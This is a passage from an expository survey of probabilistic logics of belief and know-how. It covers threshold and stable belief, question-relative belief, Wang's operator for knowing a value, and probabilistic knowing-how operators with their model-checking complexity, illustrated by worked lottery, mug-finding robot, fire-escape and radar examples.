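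This cannot happen with a threshold *t* above about 0.62. The probability that the parcel is both late and at the depot is at most 1 − *t*, and the probability that it is at the depot is at least *t*, so after the discovery the probability that it is late is at most (1 − *t*)/*t*. That is below *t* whenever *t* is more than (√5 − 1)/2. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) compares five principles of stable belief that all hold in the AGM model, and finds that threshold belief satisfies only this ban on reversals, even with a high threshold.

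### Stable sets

Another response keeps closure and restricts which sets of worlds can represent an agent's beliefs. The main reference is Leitgeb (2014), *The Stability Theory of Belief*. Suppose every world has a positive probability, and let *r* be a number that is at least one half and less than 1. A set of worlds X is stable if, for every set Y that shares at least one world with X, the conditional probability P(X | Y) is greater than *r*. In other words, X stays more probable than *r* after the agent learns anything compatible with X.

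To show that X is stable, it is enough to check the least favourable Ys, which leave a single world *w* from X and everything outside X. Given such a Y, the probability of X is P(*w*) divided by the sum of P(*w*) and the probability of everything outside X. This is greater than *r* exactly when P(*w*) is more than *r*/(1 − *r*) times the probability of everything outside X. So X is stable if each of its worlds passes this test. When *r* is one half, the factor is 1, so each world in X must be more probable than everything outside X taken together.

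An example shows how this relates to thresholds. A robot is looking for a mug, which is in cupboard A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3, and C and D with 0.05 each, the same probabilities as in an example from Flaminio and colleagues.

| Threshold | What the robot accepts | Is this closed under consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | "In A" and what follows from it | Yes |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | "Not in B", "not in C" and "not in D", among others | No: together they imply "in A", which has only 0.6 |
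| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | "In A or B" and what follows from it | Yes |
| Above 0.9, up to 0.95 | "Not in C" and "not in D", among others | No: together they imply "in A or B", which has only 0.9 |
| Above 0.95 | Only that it is in one of the four | Yes, but the robot has no view about where the mug is |

With *r* at one half, the stable sets are {A}, because 0.6 is more than 0.4; {A, B}, because 0.3 is more than 0.1; and the set of all four. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which are the upper ends of the three ranges where closure holds. *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, by Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, shows that threshold beliefs are closed under consequence exactly when they come from a stable set in this way. A threshold is therefore compatible with closure, but the agent cannot fix the threshold in advance. For this robot, closure holds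 at 0.9 but fails at the stricter threshold of 0.95.

If the agent's beliefs come from the smallest stable set, a higher *r* makes the agent more cautious. When *r* is 0.5, the robot believes that the mug is in A, though its credence is only 0.6. When *r* is 0.7, the factor is 7/3. {A} is then not stable, because 0.6 is less than 7/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.93, but {A, B} is stable, because 0.3 is more than 7/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23. The robot therefore believes only that the mug is in A or B. When *r* is 0.75, {A, B} is not stable either, and the robot believes nothing about where the mug is.

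Beliefs of this kind are attractive because they hold up under new evidence. If the robot opens A and finds it empty, its credence in "A or B" falls from 0.9 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is still above one half. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses the term "resiliently high credence" and studies the resulting rules for revising beliefs.

### What stability costs

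In the fair lottery each of the 100 worlds has probability 0.01. If a set of worlds leaves out at least one, the omitted worlds have a total probability of at least 0.01, and no world in the set is more probable than that. The only stable set is therefore the set of all the worlds, and the agent believes only that some ticket will win. This removes the contradiction, but the agent no longer believes that ticket 1 will lose, although the probability that it will lose is 0.99.

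The agent can regain this belief by dividing the possibilities differently. If it considers only whether ticket 1 wins or loses, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, and the set containing only "ticket 1 loses" is stable for any *r* below 0.99. It can do the same for ticket 2, but no single division lets it believe of every ticket that it will lose. Suppose it lists *k* tickets separately and groups the rest as "another ticket wins". For *r* = 0.95, this last possibility forms a stable set if 100 − *k* is more than 19*k*, so the agent can believe that four listed tickets will lose, but not five. For *r* = 0.5, it can believe this of up to 49 tickets.

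This dependence on how the agent divides the possibilities is worse in the mug example, because the extra detail need not have anything to do with the mug. Suppose that *r* is one half and the robot believes that the mug is in A. Its designer then adds a variable for whether the hall light is on, which has a probability of one half and is independent of where the mug is. Each world splits into two. The two A worlds now have 0.3 each, which is less than the 0.4 outside, so the robot no longer believes that the mug is in A. It still believes "A or B", because the B worlds have 0.15 each and only 0.1 lies outside. If the designer adds a similar variable for the heating, the B worlds fall to 0.075 each and the robot loses that belief too. It has lost both beliefs without learning anything, and its credence in A is still 0.6.

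A threshold on its own doesn't make beliefs depend on how finely one divides the worlds, because the probability of "in A" is the same under every division. The designer has to choose between beliefs that can contradict one another and beliefs that depend on which variables are in the model. That dependence is a serious drawback for a robot whose model somebody extends every month, even if a philosopher can say that the context determines the right division.

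### Belief relative to a question

*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) accepts the dependence and defines belief relative to a question, which divides the possibilities into answers. Given a threshold *t*, the agent ranks the answers by their probability on its evidence. An answer stays open if the answers more probable than it have a total probability below *t*. The agent believes whatever is true in all the open answers. Closure follows for the same reason as in Hintikka's account, and whatever the agent believes has a probability of at least *t*.

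At a threshold of 0.9, the robot believes that the mug is in A or B. At 0.95, where the plain threshold rule led to inconsistent beliefs, the combined probability of A and B is below the threshold. The robot therefore leaves C and D open too and avoids the inconsistency by forming no belief about where the mug is.

The account allows more beliefs than stability does. Take the coin that someone tosses until it lands heads, with a threshold of 0.99. The probability that heads comes within six tosses is 63/64, or about 0.984, and within seven it is 127/128, or about 0.992, so the agent believes that heads will come within seven tosses. That belief is not stable, because the chance that heads comes on exactly the seventh toss is 1/128, which is no higher than the chance of all the later outcomes together. The same is true at any other cut-off. Biasing the coin towards heads doesn't help, because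 the smallest stable set, if there is one apart from the set of all outcomes, contains only heads on the first toss. The agent must therefore either believe that the first toss will land heads or have no opinion.

Goodman and Salow's agent at first believes that heads will come by the seventh toss. If the first toss lands tails, it believes only that heads will come by the eighth. It has given up a belief after learning something compatible with everything it believed. AGM forbids this, and Leitgeb's stability condition is meant to exclude it. Goodman and Salow consider it right, and it is hard to disagree, because an agent that kept the old deadline would expect heads within fewer and fewer further tosses as the run of tails continued.

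Relative to the question of who wins, the fair lottery has the same result as before, because all the tickets are equally likely to win and the agent rules none of them out. Goodman and Salow point out an odd result for unequal lotteries. Suppose that Alice has 999 tickets and a million other people have 1,000 each. Each of the others is slightly more likely to win than she is, and together they have nearly all the probability, so at a threshold of 0.99 the agent believes that Alice will lose. It has no such belief about anyone else, although their chances are almost the same. Goodman and Salow prefer a version, left out of the main text for simplicity, that rules out an answer only if it is also much less likely than some other answer. At a threshold of 0.99, this means at most a hundredth as likely, so the agent no longer believes that Alice will lose.

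The philosophers Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly base belief on such one-to-one comparisons alone. Goodman and Salow show that this can lead you to believe something unlikely. Suppose a deck of cards is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades, and the question is what kind of deck it is and which card you will draw. The probability that the deck is ordinary and you draw a given card is about 0.017, while the probability of the trick deck is 0.1. If you rule out any answer that is less than a fifth as likely as another, you rule out every answer with an ordinary deck and believe that the deck is a trick one, at a credence of 0.1.

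Goodman and Salow's own account also depends on the question, sometimes heavily. They consider ten people who each toss a coin until it lands heads, with a threshold of 0.75.

| Question | Believed total number of tails | Believed round in which the last coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen to each coin? | 0 to 13 | 1 to 14 |
| How many tails will there be in total? | 5 to 14 | 1 to 15 |
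| How long until all the coins have landed heads? | 2 to 50 | 3 to 6 |

A coarse question gives the agent sharper beliefs about the question's subject and vaguer ones about everything else. The account also uses this dependence on the question to handle beliefs that are individually safe but jointly risky. At a threshold of 0.99, the agent can believe of each of ten fair coins, considered separately, that it will land heads within seven tosses. The probability that all ten will do so is about 0.92, so the agent does not believe this relative to a question about all ten.

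Adding an irrelevant variable to the question can still eliminate a belief. Suppose the robot's threshold is 0.9 and it asks both where the mug is and whether the hall light is on. If the light is on with probability one half, the robot's beliefs about the mug stay the same, because each probability splits evenly and the ranking doesn't change. But if the light is on with probability 0.9, the most probable answers are A with the light on (0.54), B with the light on (0.27) and A with the light off (0.06). These add up to 0.87, short of the threshold, so C and D with the light on stay open, and the robot no longer believes that the mug is in A or B. Goodman and Salow would say that the robot should ask only about the mug. They also call it an urgent problem to explain what determines the question, and a programmer would have to solve that problem for an artificial agent.

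### Knowing a value

Wang's privacy attacker wants to know which disease the patient has. Wang adds an operator for this, Kv^η(*t*), where *t* is a term such as "the patient's disease" and η is a threshold above one half. It holds if the agent gives exactly one value a probability of at least η. If the attacker gives three diseases probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, the operator holds at a threshold of 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, it doesn't hold at any permitted threshold.

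When η is above one half, at most one value can have a probability of at least η, because values exclude each other and the probabilities of two such values would add up to more than 1. With lower thresholds, relaxing the standard could take knowledge away. The second attacker would count as knowing the value at a threshold of 0.4, where only the value with probability 0.42 qualifies, but not at 0.35, where the one with probability 0.37 also qualifies. Statements do not have this problem, so Wang allows any threshold from 0 to 1 for them.

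The rival accounts of belief agree above one half. Suppose one value has a probability of 0.62. The set containing only that value is then stable for any *r* below 0.62, and Goodman and Salow's agent, asked for the value with a threshold of 0.6, believes that answer. Wang's operator therefore picks out the cases where an agent has settled on a single answer to a particular question. If there are only three candidates and the language has a fixed name for each, a designer could instead write that the agent gives a probability of at least η to the first, or to the second, or to the third. The operator is more useful when there are many values or they have no names, as with an encryption key.

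The lottery problem comes back when the agent combines several values. Suppose an attacker assigns a probability of 0.9, independently, to the right character in each of a password's eight positions. At a threshold of 0.9, the attacker knows each character, but the whole password has a probability of only 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Measuring the risk to the password character by character would therefore overstate it.

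### What the logic establishes

A system of axioms is sound if it proves only statements that are true in every model, and complete if it proves all such statements. Wang proves that the basic axioms are sound. Completeness is harder to prove, and the result is a restricted form called "structured weak completeness", which applies to one formula at a time.

The proof starts from a formula and a finite set that contains it, its parts, their negations and all the equalities between its terms. It then lists every complete description of a world that this set allows and the axioms do not rule out. Each description requires the agents' probabilities to satisfy a system of linear inequalities, and the proof discards any description whose system has no solution. Discarding one may leave others without a solution, so the proof repeats the test until the list stops shrinking. For each discarded description,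 it adds an axiom that excludes the combination of attitudes that caused the failure. Wang shows that any formula the enlarged axiom system does not refute is true at some world in some model.

The extra axioms thus depend on the formula, and no single list works for every formula. Wang leaves open whether the enlarged systems are sound, and as defined they are not. The construction provides only as many possible values as the formula has terms. With a single term *t* there is one value, which every agent must give a probability of 1. The proof then discards every description in which an agent does not know the value of *t*, and adds an axiom that every agent knows it. The attacker with probabilities 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21 is a counterexample. With two terms, an agent who is certain of one term's value and certain that the other term's value is different has only one value left for the other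 term. Adding spare values would probably fix this, but as it stands the theorem is about systems that also prove false statements.

Wang has also not worked out how the conditions on values affect the difficulty of checking whether a formula can be true. In the standard probabilistic logics of knowledge, this check is typically NP-hard or PSPACE-complete. (PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input, and are probably harder than the typical NP-hard puzzle.) This open question is a considerable gap because Wang's own standard for such formalisms included being computationally meaningful.

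The logic is also static, which matters because values known in this sense are easy to lose. Suppose a test result is half as likely if the patient has the leading disease as if they have either of the others. The probabilities 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 become about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, and the attacker no longer knows the value. If a later test rules out the leading disease, the second candidate rises to about 0.61, and the attacker now knows a different value. In the classical logic of knowing values, information only removes worlds, so a known value can't be lost or replaced. Wang lists observations, announcements and revision as future work.

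### Whether this is knowing at all

An attacker whose degree of belief in one disease is 0.62 counts as knowing the value even if the patient has a different one. Wang acknowledges that the operator is non-factive and describes it as high-confidence "value locking". The obvious objection is that the operator represents confident belief rather than knowledge.

The objection is correct about the word "knows", since nobody knows that a patient has diabetes if the patient does not have it. But the theorems do not depend on the word, and "is confident of a value" could replace "knows the value" throughout. For some purposes the weaker notion is the useful one. An insurer that wrongly becomes confident that a patient has a disease may still turn the patient down, and a privacy officer should worry about that too.

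But the officer would also want to distinguish a leak from a mistake, and Wang's language makes this difficult when "the patient's disease" is the only term. If two worlds differ only in which disease the patient has, and the attacker has the same distribution in both, then every formula has the same truth value in both worlds, even though the attacker is right in one and wrong in the other. The designer would need to add another operator or a term whose value is the true diagnosis.

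Goodman and Salow use the same materials to define knowledge, which must be true. On the simpler of their two definitions, an agent knows whatever is true in all the answers its beliefs leave open and in all answers at least as probable as the actual one. At a threshold of 0.6, an attacker who assigns three diseases probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 believes that the patient has the first disease, and knows it if it is true. If the patient has the second disease, the attacker still believes that it is the first, but knows only that it is the first or the second.

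This account may still be too generous, because relative to the question of whether *p* is true, an agent knows *p* whenever *p* is true and probable enough. Goodman and Salow concede that one might object by citing Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but is right only by luck, like a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. One reply is that easy questions like whether *p* is true are never the relevant ones. Another is that people do sometimes use "know" this loosely. An attacker who is right with a credence of 0.62 is fairly clearly right by luck, so a factive version of Wang's operator would need either a much higher threshold or a condition on how the attacker came by the probabilities.

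## Knowing how to reach a goal with a given probability

So far, thresholds have applied to statements and values, such as "the mug is in cupboard A" or the name of a disease. An agent that makes plans also has to judge whether it knows how to reach a goal and, if its actions can fail, how reliably it can do so.

### A plan that cannot fail

Most recent logics of knowing how build on *A Logic of Knowing How* (Yanjing Wang, 2015), which introduced the operator Kh(ψ, φ). It means that the agent knows how to achieve the goal φ given the starting condition ψ.

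Knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, and a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake. Yanjing Wang's starting condition covers these cases, since the pianist knows how to play given two good arms, and the chef knows how to bake a cake given the ingredients. Wang also requires a guarantee, because someone who happens to buy the winning lottery ticket was able to win but did not know how to.

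The model is a graph of the agent's abilities. Each point is a state, and arrows labelled with actions lead from it to the states that those actions may produce. An action can have several possible results, and some actions are impossible in some states. Kh(ψ, φ) holds if there is one sequence of actions that the agent can complete from every ψ-state, whatever results the actions have, and that always ends in a φ-state. Such a sequence is a conformant plan, as in the bomb puzzle.

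The plan must be the same for every ψ-state. Suppose a symptom has two possible causes, each curable by a different treatment. A doctor who sees only the symptom does not know how to cure the patient, and the wrong treatment may be fatal.

In an example from *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017), a patient is in pain and may have an allergy. Pills cure the pain if there is no allergy, surgery cures it if there is one, and a test reveals which is the case. Because the doctor can test first and then choose the treatment, the doctor knows how to cure the pain under the paper's definition.

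They still require a guarantee. If the pills sometimes had no effect on patients without the allergy, the doctor would no longer count as knowing how to cure them. Giving the pills again would not help, because a strategy must be certain to finish and the pills could in principle fail every time. Yet a real doctor whose pills work nine times in ten would surely claim to know how to treat the pain. Yanjing Wang left probability out only "as the first step".

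### Whether know-how has degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether know-how comes in degrees. Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1949 that a boy cannot partly know that Sussex is an English county, whereas it is normal to speak of someone "knowing in part how to do something". Opponents of intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, have argued that the two must be different because only know-how has degrees.

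Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, replies on behalf of intellectualism that degrees of know-how are a surface feature of how we talk, and that each piece of knowledge is all-or-nothing. On this view, someone who partly knows how to fix a sink knows part of the answer to the question of how to fix it, and someone who knows how to solve an equation better than the rest of the class knows a better method.

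Zhang (2022), in *Gradable know-how*, thinks this leaves out reliability. Zhang imagines species that share a method for hitting a baseball but differ in strength, so that their best batters succeed 12%, 40% or 87% of the time. The stronger species, Zhang argues, know how to hit a baseball better, although they know the same method. Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, uses learning by practice to argue that know-how comes in degrees. We learn to cook by cooking, which seems to require that we already know how. The best explanation, Piñeros Glasscock argues, is that we start with a little know-how and gain more.

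A logic can include reliability without settling whether know-how itself comes in degrees. In *How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?*, Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari define an operator Kh_q(ψ, φ) for "the agent knows how to achieve φ, given ψ, with probability at least *q*". For any particular *q*, this is either true or false of an agent. The probability belongs to what the agent can bring about, much as Hawthorne and Stanley's driver had an all-or-nothing attitude to "it is probably on the left". Someone who agrees with Pavese could therefore use the operator too.

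### Adding probabilities

Castro and colleagues change the graph so that an action leads from a state to a probability distribution over next states. Their main example is a person in a burning building who has to get out and alert the emergency services.

- The ramp leads with probability 0.5 to a place with a panic button, and with probability 0.5 to a place where the person can only phone.
- There are two staircases. One leads to the panic button with probability 0.9 and to the place for phoning with probability 0.1. For the other the probabilities are reversed.
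- There are two lifts. One works with probability 0.8, after which the person can phone. The other always fails.

The panic button always works, and a phone call gets through with probability 0.9.

The plan "stairs, then button" does not determine which staircase the person takes, and the model gives no probability for that. Castro and colleagues deal with such gaps by assuming the worst. A strategy, in their sense, settles everything that the plan leaves open. It is compatible with a plan if it carries out the plan's actions in order and stops early only when the next action is impossible. Kh_q(ψ, φ) then holds if there is a plan π such that, for every ψ-state *s*,

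inf P(the agent completes π from *s* and ends in a φ-state) ≥ *q*,

where "inf" stands for the lowest value over all strategies compatible with π.

| Plan | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, then phone | 0 | 0.72 |
| Stairs, then phone | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Stairs, then button | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ramp, then phone | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ramp, then button | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best plan by this standard is to take the ramp and then press the button. The person therefore knows how to get out and raise the alarm with probability 0.5, but no higher.

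If a model has no probabilities, only actions with several possible results, then any plan's worst-case probability of reaching the goal is either 0 or 1. Castro and colleagues show that every threshold above 0 then gives the same answer as Yanjing Wang's operator, so all the grading comes from the probabilities in the model.

### Combining know-how

The axiom Yanjing Wang considers most important lets an agent combine plans. If it knows how to get from *p* to *r* and from *r* to *s*, it knows how to get from *p* to *s*. When plans need only succeed with a given probability, the axiom holds only in a weaker form. If a robot knows how to reach the laboratory with probability 0.9, and from anywhere in the laboratory knows how to find a sample with probability 0.9, it knows how to find the sample with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probabilities can be multiplied because the second guarantee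 holds from every state in which the first stage can succeed. With ten such stages the guarantee falls to about 0.35, so an agent that wants 0.9 for the whole task needs nearly 0.99 at each stage.

Other combinations of know-how fail even without probabilities. Fervari and colleagues remark that someone can know how to get drunk and know how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. Conjunction can therefore fail for know-how without any threshold, whereas for belief the threshold caused the failure.

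If the threshold is low, the lucky lottery player again counts as knowing how to win, since someone who can buy one of a hundred tickets knows how to win with probability 0.01. This is harmless as long as the probability is stated, but it leaves open how high *q* must be before one can omit it and simply say that someone knows how. The answer seems to depend on the task. Zhang's human batters plainly know how to hit a baseball, though they succeed only about 40% of the time, but nobody would say that a pilot who lands safely that often knows how to land.

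### Plans the agent cannot tell apart

On the definitions so far, an agent knows how to do something whenever a good enough plan exists in the model, even if the agent is unaware of that plan. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (2021) adds the agent's own view of its plans. The agent is aware of only some plans, and it sorts these into classes of plans it regards as equally good, whether or not they are. To know how to reach a goal, it must have a class in which every plan works.

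Castro and colleagues add probabilities to this in two ways. In one, the agent commits to a plan at the start, so every plan in the class must succeed with probability at least *q*. Suppose the person in the fire sees no difference between "ramp, then phone" and "ramp, then button". The guaranteed probability is then the lower of the two plans' probabilities, 0.45 and 0.5. If she also sees no difference between the ramp and the stairs, it falls to 0.09, because she might take the worse staircase and then stick to phoning.

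Sticking to the button plan makes no sense once the ramp has led to a place without a button, so the adaptive version lets the agent switch between plans in the class, as long as what it has done so far is the beginning of one of them. If the person takes the ramp, then presses the button if there is one and phones otherwise, the probability of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. With the larger class, the worst case is the staircase that usually leads away from the button, where the probability of success is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

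| Plans that the person regards as equally good | Committed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp then phone, ramp then button | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| The same two, stairs then phone, stairs then button | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The improvement is large, but it does not come from choosing well. Castro and colleagues say that their adaptive agent "chooses with no criteria" among the options it considers equivalent, and their definition still assumes the worst choice. In another of their examples, action *a* leads to one of two states with equal probability. Action *b* then succeeds with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and for action *c* these probabilities are reversed. An agent committed to *a* then *b*, or to *a* then *c*, succeeds with probability 0.5. An adaptive agent might always pick the wrong action, so it is guaranteed a success probability of only 0.1. An agent that could see which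 state it was in and knew what to do there would reach 0.9.

The person in the fire does well only because the model allows just one way of calling for help in each place, so she can never choose wrongly. Suppose the designer also let her try the other way, always without success, by feeling for a button that isn't there or phoning from a spot with no signal. The committed values for the ramp would stay at 0.45 and 0.5, but the adaptive value would fall from 0.95 to 0, because the worst strategy always picks the futile action. Both models describe the same building, so the adaptive value depends on whether the designer treats a futile action as impossible or as possible but useless.

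The same choice decides the case of the doctor with two possible causes and two treatments. Castro and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the wrong treatment is impossible from the start. The adaptive agent then knows how to reach the goal with probability 1, although it does not know which treatment to give. Yanjing Wang designed the original operator to rule out such cases.

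A person who can tell "ramp, then phone" from "ramp, then button" has two classes of one plan each, and the better plan reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Oddly, if she stops being able to tell them apart, her probability rises to 0.95. In Hintikka's models, an agent never learns more about the world by distinguishing fewer worlds. It therefore seems better to read an adaptive class as a single flexible plan than as a gap in what the agent can tell apart, and this reading is useful to a designer.

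### What a computer can decide

To use these operators, a program must be able to decide whether a formula holds in a given model. Without probabilities this is hard but possible. Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026) report in *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* that this problem, called model checking, is PSPACE-complete for Yanjing Wang's operator. There are infinitely many plans, but at each step only the set of states the agent might be in matters, and a model with *n* states has at most 2^*n* such sets. If a plan returns to a set it has already passed through, cutting out the loop gives a shorter plan with the same result. A program therefore never has to search plans longer than 2^*n* steps, and it only has to remember the current set.

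With probabilities, the search must track a distribution over states at each step, and there are infinitely many distributions. The robot that kept drying its gripper had a new credence in "wet" every time. The distributions may never repeat, so the search has no natural end. Castro and colleagues prove that model checking for their basic operator is undecidable. The proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and move between finitely many states with fixed probabilities for each letter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some string gives it a probability of at least *q* of ending in an accepting state. If letters are actions and strings are plans, this is exactly the question of whether Kh_q(start, accept) holds.

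This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. A program can calculate the worst case for any one plan by working backwards from the last action, so by trying longer and longer plans it will eventually find a good enough one if there is one. But it cannot, in general, establish that there is none. The problem does not arise if plans are limited to, say, fifty steps, though there may be an enormous number of them to check. It also does not arise when *q* is 1, because a plan must then succeed on every path with nonzero probability, so it is again enough to track sets of states.

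Committed classes do not remove the undecidability. If a class contains every possible plan, Kh_q fails exactly when some plan's probability of reaching the goal is below *q*, and Castro and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide whether such a plan exists. Their proof uses an infinite class. For a short list of plans, a program could check each one.

For adaptive classes, model checking takes polynomial time if a finite automaton describes each class. Such an automaton accepts exactly the plans in the class, and in this setting its main job is to record how far the agent has got. For the two ramp plans it needs three states: nothing done, ramp taken, and help called. The algorithm then works in four steps:

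1. It combines the model and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as "at the panic button, ramp taken". An action is possible in a pair only if both the model and the automaton allow it. The model's probabilities determine the next place, and the automaton determines the next stage.
2. It adds a new starting state with an arrow to every ψ-state, so that the worst starting point counts.
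3. It computes the lowest probability, over all strategies, of reaching a pair that combines a goal state with a completed plan.
4. It repeats this for each class. If the result is at least *q* for any of them, Kh_q(ψ, φ) is true everywhere, and otherwise it is false everywhere.

In the fire example, the value of "at the button, ramp taken" is 1 and the value of "at the place for phoning, ramp taken" is 0.9, so the value at the start is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Linear programming finds these values in polynomial time because an adaptive strategy can respond to the actual state. The worst choice in each pair therefore depends only on that pair, and the program needs one number per pair instead of a record of whole distributions.

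The algorithm needs a small repair. Castro and colleagues define success as ending in a goal state, but step 3 counts a run as successful once it passes through a goal state at the end of some plan in the class. The two differ when one plan is the beginning of another. For example, if a class contains "ramp, button" and "ramp, button, go back inside", the worst strategy goes back inside, so the probability of success is 0 by the definition, but the algorithm returns 0.5. One can fix this by letting a run stop wherever a plan in the class ends and counting it as successful only if it stops in a goal state. The computation remains polynomial.

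For comparison, several logics of knowing how do not use probabilities. *Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang, 2021) lets agents' plans branch on what they know, and lets agents reason about each other's know-how. In one example, a local doctor can do a special scan and a specialist in another city can interpret it. Neither knows how to cure the patient alone, but the local doctor knows how to bring about a situation in which the specialist does. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) treats groups that pool their knowledge and actions. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete* (Wang and de Haan, 2026) shows how hard it is to check whether a formula about such groups holds in a given model. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems.

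| Logic | What the agent may do | Probabilities | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjing Wang | Follow one fixed sequence | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Classes of plans | Follow any plan in a class | No | Polynomial time |
| Li and Wang | Branch on what it knows | No | Polynomial time |
| Liu and Wang | Act as a group that pools knowledge | No | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Castro and colleagues, basic | Follow one fixed sequence | Yes | Undecidable |
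| Castro and colleagues, committed | Follow any plan in a class | Yes | Undecidable |
| Castro and colleagues, adaptive | Switch between plans in a class | Yes | Polynomial time |

Probabilities do not always make the problem harder. Blind plans make it undecidable, but an agent that can react to its situation is easier to analyse, even when its actions are unreliable. Castro and colleagues plan to add the adaptive algorithm to PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems.

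Deciding whether a formula could be true in some model is a separate problem, and an easier one for Yanjing Wang's operator. Areces and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete. We can make it true that an agent knows how to get from ψ to φ by adding an action that leads from every ψ-state to φ-states, so the only requirement is that φ holds in some state or ψ holds in none. Castro and colleagues do not examine this problem for Kh_q, and they leave axioms for their logics to future work.

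### What stays all-or-nothing

Kh_q is graded only by the chances that actions succeed. The plan's probability of success must be at least *q* from every ψ-state, however unlikely that state is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person in the fire is in an annexe where the ramp is locked, and otherwise she is in the main building. "Ramp, then button" now has an overall success probability of 0.495, but its worst case is 0, so it no longer shows that she knows how to get out with any probability above 0. Castro and colleagues use the wet gripper to motivate their logic, but if a robot's gripper may start wet or dry, Kh_q gives the same result whether the robot's credence in "wet" is 0.1 or 0.3.

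The same difficulty arises within a plan when there are two staircases. If the person is 90% likely to find the better one, "stairs, then button" succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, much better than the ramp. The operator still ranks the ramp higher because it evaluates the stairs plan using the worse staircase.

A designer who has these probabilities can add them to the model as a random first step. From a new starting state, a "begin" action leads to the main building with probability 0.99 and to the annexe with probability 0.01. This works for the basic operator, but it fixes the credence in the starting state, so an agent with a different credence needs a different starting state.

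Conformant probabilistic planning, as in the planner of Kushmerick and colleagues, begins with a probability distribution over starting states. *A dynamic epistemic framework for reasoning about conformant probabilistic plans* (Li, Kooi and Wang, 2019) treats such plans in a logic of how actions change an agent's information. This is closer to what the gripper robot needs than the worst-case approach, which suits a designer who has no trustworthy probabilities for the starting states or who faces an opponent who may choose the starting state.

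### Grading the agent's information

Naumov and Tao (2020), in *Knowing-How under Uncertainty*, instead grade how precisely the agent can tell what state it is in. In their example, a self-driving truck approaches a junction, and a car that should give way does not slow down. The truck will avoid a collision by accelerating if the car is travelling at 58 miles per hour or less, and by braking if it is travelling at 56 or more. The car is travelling at 55.

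If the truck's radar is accurate to within 6 mph, the speed could be anything from 49 to 61, and neither action is safe at every speed in that range. One of the actions would avoid the collision, but the truck does not know which. If the radar is accurate to within 2 mph, the range is 53 to 57, and accelerating is safe. Naumov and Tao write H²φ for knowing how to achieve φ with a precision of 2, so here H²φ holds and H⁶φ does not. In general, H^cφ holds if a single action achieves φ from every state within distance *c* of the actual one. The truck has such an action for any *c* up to 3.

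They label knowledge in the same way, so it is possible to reason about what one agent knows of another's know-how. An autonomous car behind the speeding one can also measure that car's speed to within 2 mph, which here leaves a range of 53 to 57 mph. The autonomous car knows that a truck with the poor radar does not know how to avoid the collision, because this is true at every speed in that range. It does not know that a truck with the good radar knows how, because the speed could be 56.5 mph. The good radar would then leave a range of 54.5 to 58.5 mph, and neither action works across that whole range.

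One of Naumov and Tao's axioms describes how know-how loses precision when an agent reflects on it. If an agent knows how to achieve something at precision *c* + *d*, it knows at precision *c* that it knows how at precision *d*. The truck knows how at precision 3, so it knows at precision 1 that it knows how at precision 2, but it does not know at precision 3 that it knows how at precision 3. The clock hand read from a distance was a similar case, since one could know its position without knowing that one did. Naumov and Tao prove that their axioms are complete, which nobody has yet done for Kh_q.

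Distance doesn't account for how likely each speed is, though. Every speed within the radar's range counts equally, speeds outside it are ignored, and the chosen action must work at every speed within the range. H⁶ is false, which is a good reason to fit a better radar but doesn't help the truck choose between accelerating and braking. If all speeds between 49 and 61 were equally likely, accelerating would avoid the collision with probability 9/12, or 0.75, and braking with probability 5/12, or about 0.42, so a truck that has to do one or the other should accelerate.

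### Losing know-how

In both logics, learning more about the starting state never takes know-how away. For Kh_q, it narrows down the ψ-states, and a plan that reaches *q* from all of them also reaches it from those that remain. For Naumov and Tao, a better radar shrinks the range, and an action that was safe across the whole range is still safe. So know-how in these logics has grades, but, as with Hintikka's knowledge, new information about the agent's situation can only add to it.

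An agent that plans with a distribution over starting states can lose know-how when it gets new evidence. Suppose the person in the fire has a credence of 0.1 that she is in the annexe with the locked ramp. Her plan of using the ramp and the button then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of getting her out. She passes a sign that raises that credence to 0.5, and the plan's probability of success falls to 0.25. If she needs a probability of at least 0.4 and has no better plan, she knew how to get out before she saw the sign and no longer does. The logics of Castro and colleagues and of Naumov and Tao cannot express this change, because neither represents how likely the agent thinks each starting state is. They also treat the model as fixed, so if the person discovers that the panic button is broken, somebody has to draw a new graph.

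## Revising beliefs that are held with less than certainty

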